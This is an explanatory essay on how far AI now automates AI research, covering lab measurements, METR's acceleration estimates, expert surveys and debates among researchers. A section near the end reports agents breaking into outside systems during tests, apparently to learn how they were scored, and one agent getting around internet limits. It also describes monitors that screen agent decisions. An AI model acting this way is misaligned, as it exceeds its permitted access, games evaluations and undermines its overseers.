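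Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had made the better choice. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, while the best model of the previous November had won 51%. But in another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. Because the researchers selected both samples by how well the person had chosen, neither shows how Claude would compare with a researcher on an ordinary day.

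### Who directs the work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also includes time that agents spend on hopeless ideas.

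OpenAI reports that, over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

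Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

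Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

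It is generous to say that Claude "leads" work at AL4, since a person still chooses the task and supervises it. Even if Claude led all of the work by this definition, people would still set every goal, but for far more work than they could follow in detail. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software screened more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. A separate system that reviews agents' work afterwards referred about 50 cases a week to people.

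Outsiders had asked for this kind of data. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing evidence came from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI can do. They proposed tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. A growing shift in spending from researchers to computers would be evidence of automation that doesn't depend on anyone's rating of who led a task.

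### Whole research projects

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

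The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result scored well in the test, but Anthropic says it did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

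The experiment covered only two cases and predates GPT-6 Astra, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question too harshly. But the result fits the other evidence. Agents do best when people have already decided what counts as success and a program can check it, and they have done much worse when researchers have to judge whether a result is worth having, as they do with most papers.

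### How much faster progress has become

Even if people still make the most important decisions, AI may help them progress much faster. In September Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but by November METR had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR relied partly on an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall pace of improvement had really risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

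Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. That estimate makes the two conclusions easier to reconcile. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. However, METR's range is wide enough to include a doubling from AI alone. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

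These estimates also have weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

Readers also cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that explaining what caused the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's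 judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR was at least willing to contradict Anthropic, whose public risk report it thought had understated the acceleration.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR had good reason to treat this as very weak evidence. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a trial that METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since,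 so the trial is poor evidence that AI slows programmers down now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

If AI makes research twice as fast and then helps no more than that, progress continues at the new speed without accelerating further. The process sustains itself only if each round of improvement leads to another at least as large, as with the ideas in Turing's comparison with an atomic pile. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback between AI and AI research is not yet self-sustaining.

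METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully automatic self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because the trend is only about a year old. Researchers who called unlimited bootstrapping a fallacy had watched many programs improve quickly and then stall. But none of those programs had sped up the work of a whole company, so their failures are not a good guide to when this process will stall, if it does.

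### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. OpenAI paused part of its training while it strengthened its controls, but in September another of its agents got around limits on internet access during training.

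In all these cases, the computers carried out their programs exactly, but the agents went beyond limits that the developers had told them, in the ordinary sense of the word, to stay within. The agents did what they were told only if "told" means "specified" rather than "intended". A system can therefore follow its program at every step and still not do what its makers told it to do.

### What surveys ask

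Company records cover what has already happened, so people often use surveys of experts to estimate what is likely to happen next. The experts' answers depend heavily on the question asked.

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey about the future of AI research. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

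| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel | 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics | How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce general intelligence? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Some of 2,778 authors of AI papers | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
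| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Others of the same authors | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts and superforecasters | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that general intelligence exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance, with a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

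Critics of language models often cite the AAAI result. It counts against the idea that the existing method needs only more data and computing, an idea close to the claim that one learning algorithm is enough. But the question did not define "current approaches". A respondent who thought language models needed one more idea, such as a way to keep learning after release, could answer "unlikely" and still expect human-level machines within ten years. The respondents also answered more than a year before a language model proved any of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

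Grace and colleagues' results show how much the wording of a question affects experts' forecasts. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the gap cannot come from asking different kinds of people. Quoting only one of these dates as the experts' opinion leaves out most of their uncertainty.

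The Forecasting Research Institute defined general intelligence more strictly, as a system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its panel gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has also compared the panel's shorter-term forecasts with what happened, and it says recent benchmark results suggest that the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect earlier dates, though experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks may not underestimate it for whole occupations.

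A survey can show that informed people disagree and that few of them think human-level machines are impossible, but not who is right. None of these questions was about whether a machine would reach that level by itself, so a respondent who gave an early date may have pictured thousands of engineers working on it until then. On that subject, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a workshop the center held in July 2025. The participants disagreed about how likely AI research was to become highly automated, and some saw AI as just another software tool for researchers.

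### LeCun, Pachocki and Amodei

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, is the best-known critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He was still calling them a dead end in September 2026. One of his arguments is that mistakes accumulate because the models write one token at a time. If the chance of a fatal mistake at each token is e, the chance of writing n tokens without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens but only about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

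The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to go back and check its own steps, and Astra has written long proofs that a computer verified line by line. This argument is therefore much weaker than it was.

LeCun's argument about data has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, and the child learns from it how objects behave in a way that text does not teach. Critics can reply that most of what we see each second repeats the second before, and that children born blind become just as intelligent. But blind children also learn by moving and touching, so LeCun may still be right that text is not enough.

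LeCun thinks human-level machines are possible and has started a company to work on his own approach. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system of six modules, including one that learns to predict the world and another with built-in drives, much like Byrnes's steering subsystem. People would have to design this structure, but gradient descent would train most of its parts. The system would therefore count as one learning algorithm if that term means the rule for changing the parameters, but not if it means the whole design.

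Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly draw out abilities that come from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He tracks progress in prediction with log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, so the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki credits this seemingly small change with new abilities in mathematics and computer security, although he says nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

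In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was a far better model, so most of that progress must have come from later stages of training, such as using rewards to teach the model to reason. He adds that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes comparisons unreliable. Learning to predict text seems to supply most of the raw material for a model's abilities, but it has not been enough by itself.

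Pachocki also expects AI to take over more of its own development, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that self-improvement was starting across the industry. One of his earlier forecasts was right about the direction but much too early. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research examined the claim after seven months in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and doubted that it was true even at Anthropic. By May 2026 Anthropic's own count had passed 80%.

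Pachocki and Amodei both have a commercial interest in persuading investors that their companies' models will soon do such work, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out. But they have also asked for slower progress, which seems unlikely to attract investors. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A few days later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. They can ask for this only because people still decide how much computing the models get and when training stops, and both men worry about how long that will last.
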